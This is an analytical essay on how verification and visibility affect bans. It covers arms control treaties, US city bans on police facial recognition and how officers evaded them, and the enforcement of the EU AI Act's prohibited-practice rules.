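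Inspectors have had less success with undeclared weapons. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. Less than six months later, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies involvement. Syria also declared a stockpile and gave it up, but international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. In both cases, the use of a weapon exposed the breach because it left victims and samples.

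Inspectors don't explain the whole contrast between the chemical and biological treaties. The chemical treaty came two decades later, when the Cold War was over and Moscow had already accepted inspections under the INF Treaty. Talks on adding inspections to the biological treaty failed partly because of disputes over trade secrets, export controls and research into defences against germ warfare. Daley adds that the technology made those disputes harder to resolve, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

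Long before either treaty, states tried an easier rule, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them, which is close to what AI policy would call a use ban. Vaynman and Volpe note that it covered only the most observable part of the problem. Yet Italy, which had ratified it, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the mid-1930s. Foreign doctors and reporters saw this happen, but that did little to enforce the ban because nobody was willing to punish Italy.

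### Twenty-four technologies and a dead zone

One can find individual treaties to support almost any theory, so Vaynman and Volpe tried to be comprehensive. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They then graded each technology on two properties.

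*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version must be developed separately, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted. A battleship is easy to identify as military by its heavy armour and large guns, but many drones are hard to tell from civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to monitor more closely to catch a breach.

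*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is low for nuclear technology, which has a few important uses at isolated sites, and high for aircraft. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will probably learn about many others, so monitoring exposes more secrets.

Several technologies changed over time, which is why 24 technologies produce 29 episodes:

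| Military use easy to tell apart? | How widely used? | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Niche | 2: long-range rockets since 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements met few obstacles of this kind, as with SALT I and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Yes | Widespread | 16, mostly conventional arms such as warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, which states checked with their own intelligence or with tightly restricted inspections |
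| No | Niche | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on some, with narrow rules or close inspection; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| No | Widespread | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". A rival has to inspect closely to catch a breach, but doing so exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state can't easily reduce either problem without making the other worse.

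Space technology gives the best evidence for the idea because its military and civilian uses became harder to separate over time. In the 1960s American analysts thought they could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become part of ordinary military operations and commerce. The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted it wasn't a weapon but couldn't work out how to prove it.

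Relations between the superpowers were often bad in those years, but that can't fully explain why they didn't agree about satellites, because they did agree about missiles. They signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first satellite talks were making no progress, and the INF Treaty in 1987, when the third round was beginning.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

AI isn't one of the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them, but in their conclusion they predict that it will fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its software, so a rival would need access to the software to tell them apart. But armed forces and companies will use related software almost everywhere, and few states would want to show it to a rival. In a quick grading of technologies outside the main study, they also put semiconductors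 and high-performance computers in the dead zone.

They suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, since outsiders can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it. The case for use bans is very similar. They acknowledge that this approach lets states respond only after the damage is done.

Nuclear power is a good test of this pessimism because it started with the same detection problem. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and the two activities look alike from outside. Even so, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites. States declare what nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it and install cameras to monitor it.

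Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear technology is niche. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from German reactors, but they didn't seem to fear for the rest of the country's defences. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

Under the early safeguards, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and Baker finds that they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. This frightened governments into giving inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites, with tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure in countries under the strengthened rules, though a perfectly hidden breach would not appear in the record. Still, the history suggests that states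 can make a hidden activity inspectable if they are frightened enough and willing to pay for it.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count the material a country needs to make a bomb. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has always depended on physical measurements like these, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody can measure an AI model in a comparable way, because research on models' inner workings doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

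The nuclear rules also require less than a limit on AI capabilities would. A country may have enrichment plants and physicists who could design a bomb, as long as it builds no bomb and inspectors can account for its nuclear material. Several countries without nuclear weapons could probably make one fairly quickly. Banning labs from having a model *able* to help make a pathogen would be more like banning countries from being able to build a bomb, and the nuclear treaties contain no such ban.

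Data centres look like a more promising target for limits than models. Daley places the large computing clusters that train frontier models between missile silos and biotechnology. These clusters are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. But a single cluster may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency, and an inspector trying to find out what it trained could learn about all three. Frontier training might move out of the dead zone if it stayed in a handful of dedicated sites, as uranium enrichment did. It is hard to see how a finished model could leave that zone, because it is a file that fits on a few hard drives.

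### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human decision. Outsiders can see the attack but not whether a person or the software selected the target. A software update could let a remotely piloted drone select its own targets without changing its appearance. Even if investigators recovered the drone's computer and found that it could select targets, they couldn't be sure it had selected the one that was attacked.

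Drones themselves have also become harder to limit. Vaynman and Volpe count early drones among the technologies that states managed to restrict without inspections. But they put drones since 2006 in the dead zone, because cheap commercial models have spread widely and many military drones look just like them.

A treaty is still far off. Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Before the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting the negotiations that Guterres had wanted to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Countries at the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord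 by 2028. The accord's rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific enough to be useful. In the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

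Verification hardly comes up in these reports. Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop the weapons, and the consensus rule gave each a veto. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether states would comply with a ban after signing it. They show that states may refuse even to start negotiating a ban on a use they consider valuable enough.

### Other reasons treaties succeed or fail

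Twenty-nine episodes aren't many, and only two of them fall into the easiest category. The grading also takes judgement. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche in armed forces, with related civilian technology throughout the economy, but they place chemical technology in the niche group and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. There may be good grounds for separating them, but the choice matters because these two technologies provide one of the clearest contrasts between a treaty with inspections and one without. If biotechnology joined chemistry, the dead zone would have no agreements, and the niche group would include a treaty that failed to stop an enormous secret programme, which would need explaining.

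Negotiators don't always give their real reasons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, but it was also developing missile defences for use in space, which such a ban might have restricted. The verification problem was real, but it was also a convenient reason to oppose a ban. Archives contain plenty of evidence that verification problems sank arms control deals, but some of it was written by people who never wanted a deal.

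Other historians look first at what the parties wanted. SALT I came as the Soviet Union was reaching rough equality in long-range missiles, which gave both sides more reason to accept a freeze. *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together through the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they would enforce an agreement. Observability is still relevant, but it may have determined the form of an agreement more often than whether the parties reached one.

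States have also been quick to ban weapons they could do without. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, after advisers judged that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which hardly any army had deployed. The laser ban has mostly held without inspectors, and it probably would have held even if breaches had been much harder to see. The biological ban shows the risk of relying on states not wanting a weapon, because the Soviet Union turned out to want biological weapons.

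Detecting violations also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will survive. Japan openly abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s. The United States caught Russia developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, objected for years, and left the treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

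## Have bans on police facial recognition held?

Officers in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans kept obtaining facial recognition results that local rules forbade, and for a year or more hardly anyone outside the police knew. San Francisco had become the first American city to ban police use of the technology in 2019. By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had bans, according to an industry count in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. These bans ought to be easy to enforce, because police use the technology in cities with newspapers, courts and public-records laws, and a force that cheats doesn't gain a permanent lead over anybody.

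### What a passer-by can see

In a live facial recognition system, a *camera* films the street and *matching software* turns each face into a set of numbers. The software compares these with the numbers for faces on a *watch list* of people the operator wants to find. When it finds a likely match, it sends an *alert* with the person's location. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) describes a system in which the cameras hung from balconies on Bourbon Street and police officers received the alerts through a phone app.

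People on the street can see a police camera but not whether it matches faces. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* describes bulky cameras in New Orleans' French Quarter that swivel to follow whatever moves. These cameras are easy to see, but only about 200 of the roughly 5,000 in the network match faces. When a reporter for NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* visited Bourbon Street in December 2025, seven months after a national newspaper had exposed the system, most people there still seemed unaware that the cameras could identify people by their faces.

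Police more often use facial recognition without a camera of their own. After a crime, an officer takes a still from, say, a shop's security video and has software compare it with a database of photos. These retrospective searches are routine in the United States, where live matching is very rare. EU law also restricts live matching more tightly than retrospective searches. Officers run retrospective searches at a desk, where passers-by can't see them. San Francisco and Austin banned both kinds, and all the known breaches there are retrospective searches.

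### Asking the neighbours

San Francisco's ban took effect in July 2019. It forbids city departments to run facial recognition systems or use results from other agencies' systems. In May 2020 an officer investigating two robberies and an assault sent photos of the suspects to a fusion centre, an office where law enforcement agencies pool intelligence, and asked for a facial recognition search. In June 2021 a second officer asked the fusion centre, and then the police in neighbouring Daly City, to identify the suspect in a stabbing. None of the searches produced a match. A colleague later recognised the stabbing suspect from a police bulletin.

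These details come from a disclosure the San Francisco Police Department (2023) sent to the city's Board of Supervisors. The department counted four requests, but one covered two crimes, so The Washington Post counted at least five searches in its May 2024 review.

The first officer might have pleaded ignorance, because the department didn't hold its first training on the law until September 2020, 14 months after the ban began. The second officer had less of an excuse, because the whole force had received a bulletin in January 2021 stating that it was unlawful to get such information from outside agencies.

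A police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, told The Washington Post that the requests broke the ordinance and that the department hadn't authorised them. He said it was "absolutely false" that the force did this routinely. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, alleged that officers also sought searches deniably by sending neighbouring forces "be on the lookout" flyers with suspects' faces, which those forces might run through facial recognition without being asked. Sernoffsky called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

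At least one match arrived much as Boudin described. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle found that the fusion centre had picked up a photo from a police crime bulletin and sent back a lead, as Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* recounts. The police charged a man with firing a gun illegally. They said they hadn't asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The centre's director said his analysts always pass on a match. The ban is hard to apply in such cases because an officer can't easily ignore a name that another agency has volunteered, and an outsider can't tell whether the officer used it.

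Austin's council banned facial recognition in June 2020, a month after the murder of George Floyd. It also tried to prevent workarounds by forbidding city employees to use "information obtained" from the technology. The city manager could approve an exception in an emergency. But Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had no ban and paid for Clearview AI, a face-search service.

Austin officers emailed Leander's police at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024 to ask for facial recognition searches. In at least seven other cases Leander supplied results, although it isn't clear that anyone had asked for them. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives recommended him to one another. Some searches apparently worked. An Austin officer replied to one set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much."

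Clearview tried to prevent some of this sharing. It barred customers from lending their accounts to other agencies and said it would restrict a feature for exporting results, but the Leander officer pasted results into emails. Austin's police department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them for violations.

Defendants had little chance of uncovering any of this. The Washington Post found that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. Police treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence to use in court, so in most places prosecutors don't have to tell a defendant that software picked out their face.

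### A lawsuit without a result

San Francisco's ordinance lets private groups sue if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of being told about it. Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director, Brian Hofer, helped write the law, says it received documents in 2021 confirming the outside searches. It notified the city and then sued in July 2024, alleging that the police had broken the ban more widely than they admitted and had failed to file 42 required policies on other surveillance equipment. The group wants a court order against further use and an audit covering five years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*.

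The suit has not produced a judgment. Hofer told 48 Hills (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*) that he was still litigating in mid-2026, about six years after the first known breach. The city has not penalised the department. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors recorded the searches in a resolution, but the only remedy it mentioned was the department's promise of better training. Sernoffsky wouldn't say whether the department had disciplined either officer, because personnel matters are confidential.

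### New Orleans and its private network

*New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* (Mills, 2025) reports that the city's police had used facial recognition since at least 2018. The council banned it in December 2020, after the department admitted it had hidden its use for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). In July 2022 the council reversed the ban at the mayor's request. The new ordinance let police use the technology as a last resort to search for a suspect after a crime, but not as a "surveillance tool".

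At about the same time, Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, was adding live face matching to Project NOLA, a non-profit camera network he founded in 2009. Homes, bars, churches and hotels host the cameras and pay a fee. When NPR visited, the software was checking faces against about 250 people on the network's "hot lists" and producing hundreds of hits on busy days. Some of the people listed were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had chosen to track others himself because they seemed involved in serious crime.

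Project NOLA has no contract with the city. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* reports that individual officers downloaded an app and signed up for its alerts. The council therefore had no purchase to approve, and an audit of the city's contracts would have found nothing. The alerts ran for about two years and played a part in dozens of arrests, but the people arrested weren't told about them, according to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Although an arrest is highly visible, the people arrested didn't know that the police had broken a rule.

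In April 2025, while the Washington Post was asking questions, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts. She told NPR that before the newspaper published its investigation in May, she had decided the arrangement might break the ordinance. A council member then asked for a full account of past use. The department said it had no records, although local journalists had screenshots of alerts that officers received as recently as 2024, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

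Kirkpatrick wanted the council to change the law, and her case grew stronger on 16 May, when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA says it received their details from the state police at 10:35 that morning, and that its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later. Police arrested one. State and federal agencies were still getting the alerts, so Kirkpatrick complained of a "double standard" against her own officers. She compared an alert to a citizen's call about seeing a wanted man. But she preferred a city-run system to Lagarde's because, she said, "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

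Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government one, since any host who loses trust in him can unplug the camera. He says he was open about face matching from the start, requires a case number for each police request, and won't let officers run searches themselves. But people who walk past a camera can't unplug it, and a host who unplugs one doesn't learn who was on the list.

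Two council members proposed an ordinance to legalise live recognition for missing persons and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. It would have barred using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new state law made it a felony for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agencies. One opponent on the council pointed out that officers might have to choose between violating the ordinance and going to jail. The council postponed its vote several times. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that a sponsor withdrew the proposal in August 2025, saying it needed further study. The council in effect declined to legalise the system without voting the proposal down.

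Matthew Wollenweber, a local computer security engineer, obtained thousands of pages of police records and shared them with the ACLU, which published its findings in April 2026. The records include emails from as late as November 2025 in which officers sent Lagarde photos of people they wanted him to find. On 5 November Lagarde told a detective that he expected to "switch PN back on" for the department soon and that he had already reactivated her account. Wollenweber also filed a complaint against the officers who had sent photos. The department dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search wasn't a "use" of facial recognition.

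Stanley infers that use has probably continued since November, but admits that the ACLU has no proof. The emails are better evidence that officers requested searches than that they received live alerts on their phones, and Lagarde's message suggests the alerts were still off. But the difference may not matter much in practice. Lagarde told NPR that he keeps track of whom the police are looking for and sends them "unsolicited" tips when a camera spots one of those people. Kirkpatrick's pause stopped the automatic alerts, but the network could still find the same people and pass on the same information.

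### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, the service that Leander's police used, built a database of billions of images by copying photos from social media and other websites. Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* recounts that The New York Times first brought the company to public attention in January 2020. European data protection law forbids collecting people's faces this way without a legal basis. Regulators could establish the breach fairly easily because the database is Clearview's product. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it was obeying the original order.

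Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of these fines. It maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no place of business or customers there, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable. So far that has been true in practice. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in October 2025, it said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company. Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, but in 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply and sent the case back.

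In Europe, Clearview was almost certain to be caught but very unlikely to pay, so on Becker's theory even large fines did little to deter it. Similarly, foreigners saw Italy use mustard gas in Ethiopia, but nobody punished Italy for it.

American courts had jurisdiction over Clearview, but the company had little cash. *An AI startup that doesn't have enough cash to settle* (Foody, 2024) describes a settlement that gives the plaintiffs a share of Clearview's value instead of money. A judge approved it in March 2025, with a 23% stake for the plaintiffs. They now stand to gain if Clearview sells more searches of their faces, and Wainer points out that the company's success depends on the harms they sued over.

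### Why live systems are still rare

Restraint has worked much better for live recognition. Police in Tampa tried it in 2001, but the ACLU obtained their logs and found that the system hadn't identified anyone in the police database. Stanley knows of only three American jurisdictions, all small, that installed live recognition between then and the New Orleans network, and two of them quickly backed off. Chicago and Detroit bought similar technology but never switched it on because they realised how much opposition it would provoke. The ACLU campaigns against live recognition and has an interest in making New Orleans look like an exception, but NPR also reports that police departments have mostly avoided the technology for fear of a backlash over privacy.

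Neither Chicago nor Detroit had banned facial recognition, so a legal prohibition can't explain why they held back. A norm seems to have restrained them, and it depended on the expectation that people would find out. A department that runs live recognition openly needs cameras, staff, a budget and usually a vote, any of which can provoke public opposition. Because Project NOLA was private, it needed neither a department budget nor a vote.

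The bans may also have reduced ordinary searches. Five searches in San Francisco and 13 in Austin over several years are few for big cities, and an Austin detective who wanted one had to know whom to ask in Leander. San Francisco also kept its ban when police gained access to private security cameras in 2022, and its policy still barred them from using facial recognition on the footage. But the counts are minimums, and they come from only two of the 22 places with bans. Police elsewhere may have complied, or nobody may have checked whether they did.

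### Repeals and quieter ways to weaken a ban

Politicians loosened many of these bans once voters worried more about crime, so the bans were never red lines in the strict sense. New Orleans kept its full ban for 19 months. Virginia effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then passed a law in 2022 that allowed it under certain conditions. Vermont added an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation a year after passing its ban. California let a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of 2022.

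San Francisco has weakened its law without repealing it. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police acquire surveillance equipment first and ask for approval within a year, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. SFist (2024) reports that the measure also allows police drones equipped with facial recognition. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who helped fund the measure, also donated to the centre where police coordinate their cameras and drones.

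Later proposals would make breaches harder to discover or punish. In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win suits under the surveillance ordinance. In a press release quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, Dorsey said that the fees encourage "baseless but costly lawsuits" and reward the activists who wrote the law. He has some grounds for complaint, since courts threw out an earlier suit over police use of a business district's cameras. But few non-profits could afford to sue without the fees. In *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (48 Hills, 2025), the journalist Tim Redmond objects that enforcement would then fall to the district attorney, who works with the police, and the city attorney, who represents them.

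In July 2026, with that bill still pending, the supervisors were due to consider auditing surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was one provision in a bill of more than 350 pages, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (2026). Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the ordinance, warned that within five years the city could lawfully erase the data and the deadline for suing could pass. An auditor might then discover a violation too late for anyone to act on it.

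Pressure on the remaining bans is growing. *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security plan to issue the technology to local police. Officers with this federal tool would no longer need help from police in the next town. But federal involvement can also make cities more cautious. In New Orleans, fear that immigration agents would take over a city-run system helped stop the council from authorising one.

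### How visible were the breaches?

The delays below run from the first known breach, or from the pause in the last New Orleans case.

| Breach | Who uncovered it | How long it took | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: searches through other agencies | Secure Justice, from documents; the police later reported them to the city | About a year for Secure Justice; almost three years for the police report | None for the department; any discipline of officers is confidential |
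| Austin: searches through Leander | The Washington Post, from emails and confidential sources | Two years | None announced; the department promised a review |
| New Orleans: live alerts | The Washington Post | About two years | None announced; police paused the alerts |
| New Orleans: requests after the pause | Matthew Wollenweber, from police emails | Up to a year | None; police dismissed the complaint |
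| Clearview: collecting faces without a legal basis | The New York Times | About three years after the company's founding | European fines of more than €90 million, apparently unpaid |

No passer-by uncovered any of these breaches. Stigler's arithmetic of leaks applies better to the officers who had the app or knew whom to email than to passers-by, because any of those officers could leave a record or talk to a reporter. A live network used by many officers is therefore likely to be discovered eventually, while a few requests by two San Francisco officers might have stayed hidden if nobody had asked for the documents.

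Records did more to expose the police than anything visible on the street. San Francisco's ordinance required the department to report its own searches, and many of the emails from Austin and New Orleans came out through public-records requests. Checking is easier still when a computer logs every search. A routine audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of San Francisco's licence-plate database in a single year, according to 48 Hills. Project NOLA is a private organisation, so it doesn't have to answer public-records requests, and neither does an AI company. If either emailed nobody in government, such requests couldn't reveal a breach.

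So the premise that public deployments are easy to see is true of cameras but mostly false of what police do with the pictures. Outsiders did catch the police, but only after a year or more, and the departments faced no known penalty. By Becker's reasoning, the bans should hardly have deterred anyone. Embarrassment had more effect than the law. The pause in New Orleans came after reporters asked questions, and fear of a backlash kept Chicago and Detroit from switching their systems on. Embarrassment works only while voters object, and in San Francisco a majority voted to loosen the rules.

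## Do AI laws reach models that have not been released?

American city bans and nuclear treaties differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much visibility mattered to either. The European Union's AI Act allows a closer comparison because it contains both bans on visible uses and rules that apply inside labs. Article 5 bans nine practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places. A separate chapter puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Some of those duties concern dangers a model might pose before anyone outside the company has used it.

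### Nine banned practices

Article 5 bans practices and leaves the underlying technology legal, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. For eight of the nine practices, the ban covers *placing a system on the market*, *putting it into service* and *using* it. Placing a system on the market means offering it commercially in the EU for the first time, even for free. Putting it into service means supplying it for its first use or starting to use it oneself. The ninth ban, on live facial recognition, covers only use, so companies may still sell the software.

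Banning sales as well as use makes some hidden practices easier to find. Suppose a call centre uses software that infers from its workers' voices whether they are bored or angry. The workers know that their employer records the calls, but not what the software infers from them. But the vendor has to market the software to customers, so an inspector can look for this feature in its brochure. This doesn't help if the employer built the software itself, or if the vendor advertises it as "engagement analytics" and explains what it infers only in sales meetings.

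The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists all nine practices. Sorted roughly from the most visible to the least, they look like this:

| Banned practice | What an outsider can see | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | The app, in an app store or a search result | The app's advertising and its output |
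| Collecting photos indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases | The database, if the company sells searches | A person's own photo in the results |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | The camera, but not the matching | Logs and watch lists |
| Harmful manipulation or deception | The messages, but not how the system chose them | Design documents and evidence of harm |
| Harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty | The same | The same |
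| Social scoring | A refusal of some benefit or service | The scoring method and its data |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Cameras and microphones that also have other uses | Software settings and contracts |
| Predicting from a profile alone that somebody will commit a crime | Perhaps extra attention from police | The police software and its inputs |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or political opinions | Usually nothing | The software's output |

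Only the undressing app is fully public. With most of the others, an outsider sees equipment or the effect of a decision, while the forbidden part happens in software. Exceptions make violations even harder to spot. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, so a camera used lawfully to detect distress in a crane operator looks the same as one used unlawfully to rate the operator's attitude.

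The European Commission faced a version of this problem when it reviewed the list of bans. For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials examined 3,791 AI incidents worldwide from January 2024 to May 2025, using an OECD database that relies mostly on news reports. About a fifth were close enough to the banned practices to need checking. Some seemed to fall under a ban, including cases of live facial recognition and of emotion recognition at work. The officials couldn't classify others because the summaries gave too little information. News reports are also a poor guide to breaches that nobody noticed, so such a review will tend to miss the practices near the bottom of the table.

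### When police may scan a crowd

The ban on live facial recognition has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life, or a terrorist attack that they have real grounds to expect. They may also use it to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

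Police can't rely on any of these exceptions unless their country has passed a law that allows it. They also need permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start scanning first, but they must request permission within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They also have to assess the effect on people's rights, register the system in an EU database, and notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities each time they use it.

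These exceptions make a breach harder for outsiders to recognise. A reporter who discovers that a city's cameras are matching faces still has to find out whether a judge approved it, and the police entries in the EU database aren't public. But the permit requirement helps anyone who can see the files prove a breach. If the police had no permit and didn't ask for one within a day, the scan was unlawful, and an inspector doesn't have to decide whether they had a good enough reason to scan the crowd.

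The Act classifies retrospective searches, like those San Francisco and Austin police obtained from their neighbours, as "high-risk", so it regulates them but doesn't ban them. Legislators have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

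The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but according to the Commission's report, the rules for enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement from August 2025. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties started to apply a year before the chapter that gives national inspectors their procedures.

Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would impose these fines, but many were slow to do so. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Enforcement may also be scattered within a country. Ireland's plan would divide responsibility for the bans among the central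 bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission.

A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no authority that had announced any action under them. In May 2026 the Commission still described a lack of practical experience with the bans. The Article 5 fines that several websites have reported from before then are therefore unlikely to be real. The Commission's announcement of the newest ban, in December, doesn't mention any penalties under the older ones either.

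It is therefore too early to say that companies have obeyed the bans. The public record would look much the same whether they had withdrawn forbidden products to be safe or carried on because nobody was checking. Other laws fill part of this gap in enforcement. European regulators, for example, fined Clearview under data protection law.

### The ban on undressing apps

In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, the European Commission opened an investigation into the platform over its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Commission later concluded that the AI Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities didn't apply, because an undressing tool doesn't manipulate its victims into doing anything.

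The EU was already revising the AI Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The Commission's first draft did not change Article 5, but several governments and political groups in the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on sexual deepfakes to it. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December.

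The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping these apps away from users. Victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court. The maker of an undressing app may be anonymous or live outside the EU, but most customers find the app through a few large companies that regulators know well. European regulators could not put pressure on Clearview in this way, because it sold its searches directly to police forces abroad.

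The package that added this ban also relaxed much of the rest of the law, postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months. Visible harm to identifiable victims probably helped the ban pass, as did weak opposition, since no police force or major company wanted to defend undressing apps in public. The ban is therefore a poor test of whether a ban on a visible use survives strong competitive pressure.

The ban's wording is closer to a capability limit than that of the other eight, because it applies to AI systems that *generate* certain content. It clearly covers an app built for undressing people. It is less clear whether it covers a general image generator that a determined user can get to do the same, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. In both cases, though, an inspector can examine a product that is already available to the public.

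### Duties on general-purpose models

None of the nine bans forbids a model that can help make weapons, break into networks or copy itself. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough but said it would keep monitoring it.

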